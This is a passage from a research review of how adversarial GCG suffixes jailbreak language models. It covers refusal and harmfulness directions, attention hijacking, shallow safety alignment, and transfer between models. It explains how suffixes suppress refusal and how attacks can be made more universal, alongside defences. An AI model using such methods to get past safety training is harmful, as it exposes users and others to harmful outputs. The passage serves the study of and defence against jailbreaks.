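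In *From Stories to Features*, Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, which are somewhat newer than the models in the earlier studies. They had language models write matched pairs of stories for 1,036 pairs of opposite concepts, such as honesty and deception, and used the difference in average activations as the direction for each pair. They then compared activations at the last template token with and without a GCG suffix. Some of the largest shifts were towards generating harmful content and disclosing secrets. In Qwen3-8B, one of the three largest was towards fulfilling requests written in cipher, which fits a request that ends in gibberish.

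Steering the activations back along these directions made the attacks less effective. On Qwen3-8B, the average StrongREJECT score fell from 0.53 to 0.08. Random directions lowered it to 0.38, so some of the effect came from disturbing the model in any direction. On Llama-3.1-8B, the score fell only from 0.34 to 0.20, while random directions lowered it to 0.33. Both models still refused almost no harmless requests when steered. Scherbakov and colleagues caution that a high score on one of their directions could come from a related concept, so the directions' names shouldn't be taken too literally.

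### Does the model stop registering the harm?

A suffix might change whether the model represents a request as harmful, or it might interfere only with the refusal. The earliest evidence favoured the second possibility. *Representation Engineering* (2023) describes a direction in Vicuna-13B that separated harmful from harmless instructions with over 90% accuracy, even when the researchers added a suffix that got past the model's refusals most of the time.

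Arditi and colleagues noted that this result contrasts with their own experiment, where a suffix greatly reduced the refusal signal. The two results are compatible if harmfulness and refusal are different signals. A simpler explanation could also be that the suffix lowers the scores of harmful and harmless instructions equally. Accuracy depends on the gap between the two groups' scores, so they could still be told apart.

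Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found evidence for separate harmfulness and refusal signals at different token positions. At the last token of the user's instruction, harmful requests had similar activations whether or not the model refused them. At the last template token, requests grouped by whether the model refused, so harmful requests that it answered resembled harmless ones.

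Researchers tested the distinction between harmfulness and refusal by following harmless instructions with a question about whether the instruction could cause harm. Shifting the model's activations along the harmfulness direction tended to change its answer from no to yes. Shifting them along the refusal direction usually left the answer at no, even though the same shift makes a model refuse harmless instructions when the question isn't added. In jailbreak tests, the refusal signal was generally low, but the harmfulness signal remained high for some kinds of jailbreak.

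If activations near the end of the template reflect the model's coming decision about whether to refuse, as Zhao and colleagues' result suggests, then a large push shows that the suffix has changed that decision. It doesn't show whether the suffix also changed the model's earlier assessment of harm.

Different jailbreaks seem to affect the refusal and harmfulness signals differently. Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, measured both in Llama-3.1-8B, where the two directions are close together in the middle layers and separate in the later ones. A role-play prompt lowered only the refusal signal, requests rewritten by PAIR lowered only the harmfulness signal, and requests disguised as computer code lowered both. Once the model had begun a harmful answer to either of the first two kinds of prompt, both signals were strong again, but too late to stop the answer.

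Chua and colleagues left out GCG because Arditi and colleagues had already analysed it. That analysis didn't measure harmfulness and refusal separately, and the accuracy test in *Representation Engineering* used only one suffix on one model. There is therefore better evidence that suffixes weaken the refusal signal than that they usually leave the harmfulness signal intact.

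## How does a suffix take over the model's attention?

Attention only carries information forward, so a suffix placed after the request can't change what the model computes at the request's tokens. It can only affect later computation, starting with the template tokens that close the user's turn. Working suffixes supply an unusually large share of what attention adds to those template tokens, an effect researchers call attention hijacking. The suffixes that work on the most requests tend to supply the largest share. Most of the detailed evidence comes from one small model, and optimised strings placed before the request don't show the same pattern.

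### Some suffixes work on far more requests than others

When GCG optimises a suffix on a single request, the loss doesn't measure whether the suffix works on other requests. In *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif made 1,200 single-request suffixes on Gemma2-2B and tested them on 741 harmful instructions. Most still worked on more than 2% of the instructions, and the strongest worked on 20% to 60%.

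*Stronger Universal and Transfer Attacks by Suppressing Refusals* reports an even more extreme case on Llama-2, where the best of 50 suffixes, again made for single requests, worked on 92% of all the harmful requests. That best result is little evidence of how well a typical suffix works. Typical performance seems to depend on the model, since Wertheizer and colleagues' single-request suffixes for Mistral-7B worked on other requests about half the time on average.

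The same search produces every suffix, but a few are much more general than the rest. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* found that this is partly because they push activations further from refusal. Suffix push, the measure of this shift, describes where the activation ends up but doesn't explain how the suffix moves it there.

### Tracing the path

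A suffix could influence the answer in more than one way. The template tokens can take in information from the suffix before the answer begins. Each token of the answer can also attend to the suffix directly, because it stays in the context while the model writes.

Ben-Tov and colleagues tested these routes on attacks that worked. They blocked one later part of the text at a time from attending to the suffix, so that part could no longer receive information directly from it. If an attack still worked, it didn't need the blocked route. The critical route was the one from the suffix to the template tokens.

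Cutting a route can show that it is necessary for the attack. To test whether the information it carries is enough to break refusal, the team copied attention outputs, the vectors that attention adds to the residual stream, from successful runs into failed ones. Suppose that suffix A gets a rye bread recipe out of a model that refuses baking questions, and suffix B gets a refusal. The researcher runs the model on the question with suffix B, but replaces the attention outputs at the template tokens with those recorded under suffix A. If the model now gives the recipe, the attention outputs at those few positions were enough to break refusal, even though suffix A is not in the input. Copying the outputs made failed attacks succeed.

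In another version of the test, the researchers wrote an affirmative opening into the answer themselves. The route from the suffix to the last template token stayed important, so the suffix must do more than get the first few words written. GCG optimises the suffix for just such an opening, and the first word depends on the last template token. Cutting the route could therefore have stopped the attack only by keeping the model from writing "Sure". In that case, the cut would not have weakened the attack once the opening was in place.

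The template tokens stay in the context, and every later token of the answer can attend to them. If their activations still carry a strong refusal signal, the model can write "Sure" and then refuse.

### The dominance score

To compare suffixes, the team needed to quantify how much each one contributes at the template tokens. Attention weights alone are a poor measure because a token's contribution is its weight multiplied by a vector computed from its activation. A token with a large weight and a short vector adds very little.

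Let $\mathbf{y}$ be the full attention output at one template token in one layer. It is a sum of contributions from all the tokens up to that point, so one can split it by source. If $\mathbf{y}_S$ is the part that comes from the tokens in some stretch of text $S$, the dominance score of $S$ is

$$D_S = \frac{\langle \mathbf{y}_S, \mathbf{y} \rangle}{\|\mathbf{y}\|^2}$$

The score is the share of the output $\mathbf{y}$ that this stretch of text contributes, measured along the direction of $\mathbf{y}$. Because the parts add up to $\mathbf{y}$, their scores add up to one.

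In an invented example with two dimensions, the output is (4, 3), whose squared length is 25:

| Source | Contribution | Product with (4, 3) | Dominance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suffix | (3, 2) | 18 | 0.72 |
| Request | (1, 0) | 4 | 0.16 |
| System prompt and template | (0, 1) | 3 | 0.12 |
| Total | (4, 3) | 25 | 1.00 |

A share can also be negative if its contribution points against the total. The other shares then add up to more than one.

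The suffix is the last thing the user types, right next to the template tokens, and any text there might get a high dominance score. But GCG's suffixes had about 1.5 times the dominance of other kinds of suffix.

Among the GCG suffixes, the more dominant ones also tended to be more universal. The correlation was moderate, at 0.55 at layer 20 of the model's 26, corresponding to about 30% of the variation in universality. Other factors must explain much of the difference between a suffix that works on 5% of requests and one that works on 50%.

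Direction may explain some of the rest, since the score ignores it. Rotating every vector in the table by the same angle would leave the shares unchanged, but the output might then strengthen refusal instead of weakening it. So a suffix can dominate the template tokens and still add nothing that helps the attack. The shifts that Scherbakov and colleagues measured in those tokens give some idea of what working suffixes add, and one shift was towards gaming the model that scores answers during training.

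### Turning the effect down, and up

If hijacking causes the jailbreak, weakening it should restore refusals. Ben-Tov and colleagues tested this with a method called hijacking suppression, which damps only the strongest 1% of the contributions into the template tokens. It at least halved the attack's success rate across their tests. On Gemma2, the rate fell from 60% to 9%, and the model lost little of its usefulness on ordinary tasks.

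The result is persuasive in large part because the model loses little usefulness. Damaging a model at random would also stop it from writing harmful answers, but only because it could no longer write good answers of any kind. Even with damping, 9% of attacks still succeed, either because some suffixes spread their effect over many weaker contributions or because damping doesn't always reduce the strong ones enough.

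The team also made the search favour suffixes that hijack more strongly. In some cases the resulting suffixes were up to five times as universal, with no extra computation. A year earlier, *AttnGCG* (2024) had taken a similar approach, adding the model's attention scores to the objective to draw attention towards the suffix. It reports higher success rates both on the source models and in transfer, though the gains didn't extend to the newest closed models of the time, such as GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. So the link between attention and success helps predict what happens inside the model used for the search, but isn't guaranteed to hold for a different model.

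These interventions are better evidence than the correlation because the researchers changed the contributions and observed the outcome. However, the evidence is limited because it comes from few models. Nearly all the fine detail about universality comes from Gemma2-2B, which has about two billion parameters.

### Does the request lose attention, or does the suffix gain it?

Other groups have found related patterns on larger models, using different measures. Hu, Chen and Ho (2025), in *Attention Slipping*, looked at the request instead of the suffix. They added up the attention weights that the last input token gives to the request, and compared the total under attack with the total for the request alone:

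$$\text{attention rate} = \frac{\text{attention to the request during the attack}}{\text{attention to the request with nothing added}}$$

They computed this for every attention head in four open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, using 100 AdvBench requests. The rate fell in all four models during a GCG run. In Gemma2-9B, the median rate across heads fell from about 0.8 to about 0.3. A head that gave the request 40% of its attention before any string was added would, at those rates, give it 32% with the unoptimised starting string and 12% with the finished suffix.

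Part of the drop occurs because the attention weights in each head always sum to one, so adding any text takes some attention away from the rest. This is presumably why the rate was below 1 before the search had achieved anything. The further fall from 0.8 to 0.3 is more informative, because the length of the suffix didn't change.

Hu and colleagues then replaced a random portion of the added text in finished attacks with the letter "x" and repeated their measurements. The more of the original text they kept, the more often the attack worked and the less attention the request received. The same held for two quite different jailbreaks, one that wraps the request in a readable story and one that puts a long series of examples before it. They conclude that the loss of attention is universal to jailbreaks. But replacing the text destroys whatever makes an attack work, along with everything that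 accompanies it, so the loss of attention may not be what makes the attack succeed.

Their defence, which concentrates the model's attention on fewer tokens, leaves the same doubt. It reduces successful attacks, but they say it could work either by returning attention to the request or by concentrating it on the suffix, so that the model misses what the user was asking for. Only the first explanation would support the idea that the jailbreak works by drawing attention away from the request.

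*LLM Jailbreaks Exploit Attention Sinks* tests the suffix's influence more directly, by changing it. Language models give a few tokens, such as the marker at the very start of the text, punctuation marks and chat template tokens, far more attention than their content seems to justify. These tokens are called attention sinks, and tokens in adversarial suffixes tend to become sinks too. Amplifying the influence of these suffix sinks raised attack success by up to 276%, and weakening it cut success by up to 84%. These are relative changes, so with the largest effects, a success rate of 10% would rise to about 38%, and a rate of 50% would fall to 8%.

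This account also gives the direction of the suffix's effect, which the dominance score doesn't measure. The sink tokens add changes along the model's refusal direction, and these accumulate across layers until the refusal signal is weak. If the sinks are also the tokens that contribute most to the template tokens, then "sinks" and "hijacking" describe the same mechanism. If they are mostly different tokens, a suffix can produce the same effect in at least two ways.

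### Strings placed before the request

The results hardest to reconcile with the attention account come from putting the optimised tokens before the request instead of after it. Eddoubi and colleagues found that these prefixes worked about as well as suffixes on several models. For the attacks that succeeded, they measured the average attention from the tokens of the target sentence to the optimised string and to the request. With suffixes, the string drew more attention in the later layers, in agreement with the earlier work. With prefixes, the request kept most of the attention in most layers, but the model still complied. The pattern was clearest in Llama-2, and the other models followed the same trend.

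The prefixes received more attention in the earlier layers than in the later ones, which partly supports the attention account, though not in every case. Eddoubi and colleagues conclude that attention is misleading when measured only for suffixes and only in the middle and later layers, and they suggest combining it with measures such as the refusal direction.

A plausible reason for the difference is that a prefix comes before the request, so the request's tokens can take in information from it. The prefix may therefore have already altered the activations there by the time the template tokens draw on the request, and a method that sorts contributions by position would attribute the prefix's effect to the request. A suffix comes after the request and cannot alter those activations. Its tokens have to influence the template tokens directly, so the effect is visible in the attention the suffix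 receives.

Their measurements also differ from the dominance score because they used weights instead of weighted vectors, and looked at the tokens of the answer instead of the template tokens. So they have shown that hijacking can't be the general explanation of optimised jailbreak strings, but they haven't refuted it as an explanation of suffixes.

Some strings work in a position they were not optimised for. Eddoubi and colleagues found that suffixes optimised on Llama-2 worked on Vicuna for 24% of requests when placed at the end. Allowing a second attempt, with the same string at the front, raised this to 73%. Vicuna is easy to attack, and two attempts are better than one, but for about half of all requests the string failed at the end and succeeded at the front. The effect of those strings on Vicuna therefore can't depend on being next to the template tokens.

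### Why so much depends on the start of the answer

Hijacking acts on a few tokens just before the answer. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) argue that refusal training mostly changes the first few tokens the model writes, rather than affecting the whole answer equally. They call this shallow safety alignment, and it would help explain why a model's safety can fail at that point.

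Refusals tend to start the same way. On HEx-PHI, a benchmark of 330 harmful instructions, Llama-2-7B-Chat opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time. When Qi and colleagues made the base version of Llama-2-7B begin its answers with "I apologize, but I cannot", the share of instructions that it answered harmfully fell from 68.6% to 2.1%. For the base version of Gemma-7B, the share fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. A base model has been trained on enough text to continue an apology as an apology. Safety training could therefore make a model look safe just by making the apology likely, without changing anything else.

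To find out whether training does that, Qi and colleagues fed harmful answers to a chat model and its base version, token by token, and compared the two models' predictions for each next token. Their measure was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the chat model's probabilities $p$ and the base model's $q$, summed over the vocabulary:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_w p(w) \log \frac{p(w)}{q(w)}$$

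For example, a vocabulary might contain only "Sorry" and "Sure". If the chat model gives them probabilities of 99% and 1% for the first word, while the base model gives 10% and 90%, the divergence between the models is about 2.2. If both models give 80% and 20% for the tenth word, the divergence there is zero because they agree. In both Llama-2 and Gemma, the divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later on.

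Models have trouble recovering once they have begun a harmful answer because neither example answers nor reinforcement learning teaches them how. People who write example answers don't write ones that start out harmful and then turn into refusals. In reinforcement learning, the model is scored only on answers it produces itself, and once it has learned to open with an apology, it almost never produces a harmful opening that could be penalised.

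Such a model should fail as soon as someone else supplies the opening, and Llama-2 did. When the researchers filled in the first five tokens of a harmful answer, it continued harmfully 42.1% of the time. They then trained it further on artificial examples in which an answer starts out harmful and breaks off into a refusal, along with ordinary answers to preserve its usefulness. These are the success rates in per cent before and after:

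| Attack on Llama-2-7B-Chat | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| First 5 tokens of a harmful answer supplied | 42.1 | 2.8 |
| First 40 tokens supplied | 57.0 | 4.5 |
| GCG, HEx-PHI requests | 36.5 | 18.4 |
| GCG, AdvBench requests | 65.6 | 19.0 |

The extra training reduced quality only slightly. A judge preferred the model's ordinary answers to those of a fixed comparison model 49.5% of the time, down from 51.8%.

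The drop in GCG's success supports Qi and colleagues' view that suffixes exploit shallow training, but this view can't explain all the results in the table. After the extra training, supplied openings hardly ever worked, even when they were forty tokens long, while GCG on the HEx-PHI requests still worked half as often as before. If a suffix only produced the opening words, it should have become about as useless as the words themselves. Ben-Tov and colleagues' test with a pre-written opening also suggests that a suffix does more than this. An opening is only text for the model to continue, whereas a suffix also changes the template tokens that the model keeps using as it writes.

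Later work suggests that the effect of standard preference training weakens after the opening of an answer but does not disappear. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measured how strongly training suppressed each token of an unsafe answer. Over positions 20 to 100, suppression averaged 3.3 across three models with standard preference training and 9.0 with a staged version of it.

The template tokens seem to matter for safety even without a suffix. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) took the tokens that open the model's turn, inserted copies of them partway through an answer, and tested how well a linear classifier could tell harmful from harmless text using the activations there. The classifier worked far better on these activations than on those at the last token of the answer. Even inserting the single word "assistant" gave a much clearer signal than inserting a line break. The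 signal also grew clearer as the harmful answer got longer, although a model with shallow training has usually stopped resisting by then.

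## Why would separately trained models share the same weakness?

One explanation is that language models learn to represent text in similar ways, so an input that exploits a flaw in one model often exploits the same flaw in another. Models that represent harmless requests similarly tend to be vulnerable to the same jailbreaks, and training one model to imitate another strengthens this tendency. But most of that evidence comes from readable jailbreaks. Adversarial suffixes often fail to transfer even between two sizes of the same model. The target model's safety training and a suffix's overfitting to the model it was optimized on explain the suffix results at least as well as similar representations do.

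### Comparing two models' representations

In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, which says that models trained with different objectives, data and even media are converging on the same statistical model of reality. A jailbreak that exploits a flaw in that model of reality should work on every system that has learned it.

Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, tested a version of this idea. They measured the similarity between models by comparing neighbours, a method taken from the work on the Platonic hypothesis. They could not compare activations number by number, because the vectors may differ in length and the tenth coordinate in one model doesn't correspond to the tenth in another. They gave each model the same 10,000 harmless prompts and recorded its activation at the last template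 token, four fifths of the way through the layers. For each prompt, they listed the 100 other prompts with the closest activations. The more two models' lists overlap, the more similar the models are.

A small case shows the arithmetic. Suppose each list has only two entries, and prompt A asks how to prune a rose. In one model, the nearest prompts to A are B, about planting a hedge, and C, about mowing a lawn. In the other, they are B and D, about painting a rose. The two lists share one prompt and contain three different prompts between them, so the overlap is 1/3. The full measure pools the lists for all prompts. If $G_1$ and $G_2$ are the sets of all prompt–neighbour pairs in the two models, the similarity is

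$$m = \frac{|G_1 \cap G_2|}{|G_1 \cup G_2|}$$

If two models agree on 50 of the 100 neighbours of every prompt, their two lists contain 150 distinct neighbours, so they score 50/150, or 0.33. Random lists would share about one entry in 100 and score about 0.005.

Angell and colleagues compared models' internal representations on harmless prompts, since on harmful ones two models might look alike only because both were about to refuse. But the researchers chose the layer that best predicted transfer, which probably makes the link between similarity and transfer look slightly stronger than it is.

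### Twenty models and ten thousand jailbreaks

The team tested 20 open models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters, which gives 380 ordered pairs of source and target. The attacks came from the StrongREJECT benchmark, which applies 33 jailbreak strategies to 313 harmful requests, giving 10,329 inputs. Each model answered every input ten times, and GPT-4o-mini scored the answers from 0 to 1 for how harmful and helpful they were. Repetition mattered because the ten scores ranged from 0 to 1 for nearly one input in five.

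A jailbreak's strength was its average score on the source model, but it counted as a success on the target model if its best score there was at least 0.5. A jailbreak that scored 0.9 twice and 0 eight times on each model would have a strength of only 0.18 but still count as a success.

Angell and colleagues then tested how well a jailbreak's strength on the source model predicted its success on the target. They measured this with the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen jailbreak that worked on the target was stronger on the source than a randomly chosen one that failed. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1.

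No pair of highly similar models had a low AUROC, but some dissimilar pairs had a high one. Transfer, as measured by AUROC, therefore doesn't require similarity. This is probably because some attack strategies work better than others on almost every model, so results on one model help predict results on any other.

The AUROC also doesn't measure how many jailbreaks transfer. If only 50 of the 10,329 inputs worked on the target and they were the 50 strongest on the source, the AUROC would be 1, even though more than 99% of the attacks on the target had failed.

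The relationship was much tighter among models with at least 14 billion parameters, and Angell and colleagues suggest that it strengthens with scale. But only six of the 20 models are that large, which gives 15 pairs after averaging the two directions. Three of the six are closely related 70-billion-parameter Llama models.

Shared model families also complicate the results for the full set of models. In a talk on the work, Angell (2026) showed that models from the same family were generally more similar to each other than to other models, and said they may share training data or be distilled from one another. He added that similarity "loosely correlates" with transfer and might be a proxy for something else.

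Only two of the 33 strategies used GCG suffixes, and both reused suffixes from earlier work. The rest included role play, appeals to authority, ciphers and requests with the vowels removed. The later version of the paper, *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2026), reports that jailbreaks based on personas transferred far more often than ciphers. It suggests that natural-language jailbreaks rely on what models have in common, while ciphers depend on quirks of a particular model. GCG suffixes, which look like gibberish, could belong with either group. Angell said in the talk that different kinds of jailbreak may work through different mechanisms.

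### Training one model on another's answers

To test whether similarity causes transfer, Angell and colleagues made models more similar and checked whether transfer increased. They used distillation, training a student model to imitate a teacher's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions. The teacher never received a harmful request. The training data also included refusals the student itself had written, because fine-tuning on harmless answers alone tends to weaken a model's refusals.

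They did this with three pairs of models from different families. In the largest pair, Gemma-2 27B was the teacher and Qwen-2.5 14B the student, and similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42. This means the neighbour lists went from sharing roughly 44 entries per hundred to 59. Similarity rose by 0.10 to 0.12 in the other two pairs. Most of the change came early in training. Distillation within a family had almost no effect on similarity, perhaps because those models were already so similar.

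The first test of transfer used the same 10,329 inputs as before. The researchers selected the jailbreaks that were strong on the student and averaged their scores on the teacher. This average rose during distillation in all three pairs. The teacher didn't change, and neither did any jailbreak's score on it, so the average rose only because the set of selected jailbreaks changed.

Training a student model on a teacher's answers can make the student a better guide to the teacher's weaknesses, partly because the student starts to resist jailbreaks that the teacher resists. One example is AIM, a role-play jailbreak that asks the model to play an amoral chatbot. It worked very well on Qwen-2.5 7B but poorly on Llama-3.1 8B. After Qwen had trained on Llama's harmless answers, it began to refuse AIM too. AIM then no longer counted among the jailbreaks that were strong on Qwen, and dropping it raised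 that group's average success on Llama. Angell presented AIM as a single interesting case and said the evidence couldn't show whether such resistance comes from the teacher or is a side effect of fine-tuning.

In the second test, which is more relevant to suffixes, the team ran a variant of GCG on each student before and after distillation, then tried the new suffixes on the teacher. Suffixes from the distilled students transferred better in all three pairs. The improvement was marginal for the smallest pair, close to 50% in relative terms for the next, and larger still for the biggest.

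This is the best evidence that imitation creates a shared weakness to suffixes. But distillation changes the student's phrasing and habits as well as the arrangement of its activations, and these could affect transfer separately. The curves for similarity and transfer also didn't match closely during training, which Angell and colleagues attribute to measuring similarity at only one layer.

The distillation experiment supports Zou and colleagues' guess that their suffixes worked so well on GPT-3.5 because Vicuna, a source model for the attack, had learned from ChatGPT's outputs. The experiment shows that training a source model on even harmless answers from a target can make it more useful to an attacker. The guess doesn't explain why the same suffixes also had some success on Google's PaLM-2, whose outputs Vicuna hadn't learned from.

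### Why text can carry over when vectors do not

*Understanding Adversarial Transfer Across Modalities* tries to explain why text jailbreaks sometimes transfer between language models, while jailbreaks hidden in images had failed to transfer between vision-language models, which accept both pictures and text. Even optimising an image on eight such models at once had produced little or no transfer to others. The paper's proposed explanation distinguishes attacks on the input, which every model receives in the same form, from attacks on a model's internal vectors. Attacks on vectors should transfer only if the two models' internal spaces are aligned.

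Two hypothetical models both refuse questions about baking. They compute the same answers but store their two coordinates in opposite orders, so the refusal score is the first number in one model and the second in the other. A question about rye bread is at (6, 2) in the first model and (2, 6) in the second. Adding (−6, 0) to the activation moves the question to (0, 2) in the first model, which removes the refusal. In the second model, the same vector moves it to (−4, 6), so the refusal score is still 6. A string of text that removes the refusal in one model would also work on the other, because each model converts text into its own coordinates.

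The researchers proved a general version of this for linear models. Their attacks on the internal vectors of image classifiers and language models worked on the models they were made for but failed to transfer to others, while ordinary text jailbreaks did transfer between vision-language models.

In this account, images behave like vectors because a component called a projector turns them into vectors that the language model can process. Developers train a separate projector for each system, so a pattern of pixels that produces a useful vector in one system produces an unrelated one in another.

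The researchers also tested whether attacks transfer between models whose internal spaces are aligned. They fine-tuned a small Llama-3 model on three different datasets and saved copies along the way, which gave them 13 closely related models. Attacks on the vectors that stand in for input tokens now transferred consistently. For the same text, the activations of any two of these models had an average cosine similarity above 0.9, compared with less than 0.05 for models from different developers. Vision-language attacks also transferred when the researchers skipped the projector and optimised the vectors that enter the language model. The fine-tuned copies also shared nearly all their weights, so this experiment can't show that alignment alone was responsible.

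Two models can score highly on the neighbour test even if a vector from one fails on the other. Swapping the two coordinates in the baking example would have this effect, because it leaves every distance unchanged. The two models would have identical neighbour lists and the maximum score of 1, but the vector would not transfer. Some pairs of separately developed models come close to this. Their coordinates were almost unrelated, yet they scored as high as 0.99 on centered kernel alignment (CKA), another measure that depends on how a model arranges inputs relative to one another.

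The account explains why text attacks can transfer, but not why particular suffixes fail, since two real models never compute exactly the same function.

### Do similar models share suffixes?

Wertheizer and colleagues examined whether GCG suffixes transfer better between more similar models, using three groups of models: Mistral, Llama and one they call Eastern. For pairs from the same group, similarity as measured by CKA had a rank correlation of 0.91 with the transfer success rate, on a scale from −1 to 1. For pairs from different groups, the correlation was −0.34. Three other measures of similarity also correlated positively with transfer within groups (0.57 to 0.74) and negatively across them (−0.30 to −0.69).

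The result across groups is a problem for the hypothesis, because models in different groups are the ones that developers trained separately. One possible explanation is that Wertheizer and colleagues compared representations of harmful requests. Two models with thorough safety training might represent such requests similarly and also resist suffixes made for the other. The neighbour test avoided this problem by using harmless prompts, but hardly any of its attacks were suffixes.

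Wertheizer and colleagues also trained models to represent harmful requests differently from a reference model, and transfer fell to almost nothing. However, their comparison on Mistral-7B weakens the case that lower similarity caused the drop. When they left out the part of the training that reduced similarity, the model's similarity to the reference model, measured by CKA, was 0.58 instead of 0.28. The rest of the training still stopped transferred attacks, although the model then refused many more harmless requests.

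The two sizes of Llama-2 are another hard case. Meta trained both on the same data, with the same kind of safety training, so they should share weaknesses if any two models do. Yet Meade and colleagues found that suffixes from one failed on the other. Some of those suffixes had also failed on their source model, but *LARGO* (2025) tested only suffixes that had worked on their source and still found low transfer rates. GCG suffixes from the 7-billion-parameter model worked on the 13-billion one 5.1% of the time, and those from the larger model worked on the smaller one 12.5% of the time. Suffixes from the larger model also worked 12.5% of the time on Qwen-2.5 14B, from a different company. These percentages are consistent with samples of 78 and 40 suffixes, so one or two suffixes could change the comparison.

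Any similarity measure of this kind gives the same value in both directions, so similarity alone also can't explain why transfer differs by direction here. Nor can it explain the asymmetry that *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* found between Llama-3.2 and Qwen. The neighbour study averaged the two directions, so this problem didn't arise there.

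### The target's safety training

Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Jailbreaking Attacks*, report a particularly useful comparison. (This is a different team from the Lin and colleagues who measured how far attacks move activations.) They optimised GCG suffixes on Llama-2-7B-Chat and tried them on other models, using AdvBench requests:

| Target model | Replies with no refusal phrase | Average harmfulness (1 to 5) |
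|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 1.4% | 1.05 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.7% | 1.05 |
| GPT-4 | 27.2% | 1.80 |
| o1-preview | 43.3% | 1.53 |
| Vicuna-13B | 92.3% | 3.23 |

The first column uses string matching and overstates success on the OpenAI models, whose replies GPT-3.5 rated as mostly harmless. But the contrast between the first and last rows is too large to be an artefact of the judge. This version of Vicuna-13B and Llama-2-13B-Chat both started as the same pretrained Llama-2 model, but only Llama-2-13B-Chat later went through preference optimisation. Vicuna would probably have answered some of the requests without a suffix, but that is unlikely to account for most of the gap.

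An audience member at Angell's talk raised the same problem in the abstract. A model would represent harmless prompts almost identically before and after refusal training, yet respond very differently to harmful ones. Angell agreed that one could construct such a counterexample, but replied that harmless prompts are a more demanding test, so a correlation found with them is stronger evidence.

The Vicuna result is still consistent with shared representations being part of the explanation. A suffix found on one chat model worked on another with different chat training, so the two must share some weakness, and their related pretraining is an obvious source. The suffix's success then depends on how well the target's safety training covers that weakness.

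### Overfitting to the source

Lin and colleagues attribute the failed transfers to overfitting. They tested this by measuring how much each token influenced a model's interpretation of a request. They added the words "This intent is" to the input, removed the other tokens one at a time, and recorded how much the model's next-word prediction changed.

With no suffix, every word of an example request had about the same influence on the base version of Llama-2-7B, while the two words that made the request harmful had most of the influence on the chat version. Adding a 19-token suffix developed on Llama-2-7B-Chat reduced the influence of those two words on that model to the level of the other words, and the suffix accounted for 63% of the total. On Llama-2-13B-Chat, the suffix accounted for only 35%, the influence of the two words roughly doubled, and the model refused.

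The effect also depended on token order. When the researchers swapped the two halves of the suffix, its share in the source model fell from 63% to 40%, and the source model refused as well. The suffix evidently relied on a particular interaction between its tokens, which another model could easily process differently.

These percentages come from a single request, but across AdvBench, token influence also changed more between the two models for GCG than for PAIR, which rewrites requests in ordinary language. PAIR's prompts also drew replies without refusal phrases from Llama-2-13B-Chat 56% of the time, although the replies were seldom very harmful.

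If overfitting is the problem, suffixes optimised on two source models should transfer better. *ASETF* (2024) optimised GCG suffixes jointly on Llama-2-7B-Chat and Vicuna-7B. These suffixes worked on Llama-2-13B-Chat 26% or 17% of the time, depending on the measure of success. The requests and judges differ from those in the other studies, but both rates are well above the 1.4% and 5.1% for suffixes optimised on Llama-2-7B-Chat alone. So Llama-2-13B-Chat has weaknesses that suffixes from other models can exploit, but suffixes optimised only on the 7B model usually fail to exploit them.

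### Shared data and shared ancestry

Shared training data may cause models to develop shared representations, though the two are sometimes treated as rival explanations. The developers of GPT, Llama, PaLM and Phi all trained their models on parts of Common Crawl, a huge archive of web pages. In *Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models*, Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of models while controlling how many training examples the two had in common. Pairs with more examples in common had more similar representations in nearly all the tests, which covered image classifiers, image generators and small language models.

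Li and colleagues also tested whether learning the same task makes models' representations more similar. They built a set of 800,000 images, each showing a digit and a coloured shape, and trained pairs of models on the same images. In some pairs, one model learned to name the shape and the other the digit. In others, the two tasks overlapped partly or completely. The more the tasks overlapped, the more similar the representations became, and the effect was strongest when both data and tasks overlapped. Both causes apply to chatbots, whose developers train them on much of the same text to do much the same job. Wertheizer and colleagues cite this line of work as evidence that data overlap also drives the transfer of attacks.

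A fine-tuned model starts from its parent's weights, which ties it to its parent more closely than shared training data would. *One Leak Away* (2025) used a parent model's activations to predict which jailbreaks would also work on versions fine-tuned from it. For models derived from Llama-2-7B-Chat, predictions based on activations from roughly the 15th layer onward were right about 75% of the time or more, even for a fine-tuned version that wasn't used to train the predictor. Shared ancestry may also help explain why the strings that Hofer and colleagues tested transferred within the Qwen family but rarely beyond it. But models in one family usually share a tokenizer, training data and safety methods as well as ancestry, so transfer within a family doesn't show which of these factors matters most.

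## Do suffixes exploit flaws, real features or crowded representations?

Adversarial examples for image classifiers can exploit all three. Some rely on accidental flaws in one trained network, while others use patterns that help to classify pictures. Superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions, can also be enough to make a network vulnerable. There is less evidence about suffixes. Some optimised suffixes carry a recognisable feature, such as a response style, but many fail on every model except the one they were optimised on. The main experiments on superposition did not involve language models.

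The three accounts differ more in what they predict about transfer than about universality:

| What the attack exploits | Does it work on many requests? | Does it work on other models? |
|---|---|---|
| An accidental flaw | Yes, if the flaw affects a step that most refusals share | Rarely, even on a retrained copy of the same model |
| A real feature | Yes, if the feature doesn't depend on the topic | Usually, if the models learned from similar data |
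| Superposition | Yes, if the attack weakens a signal that most refusals share | Only if the features overlap in a similar way |

### Accidental flaws

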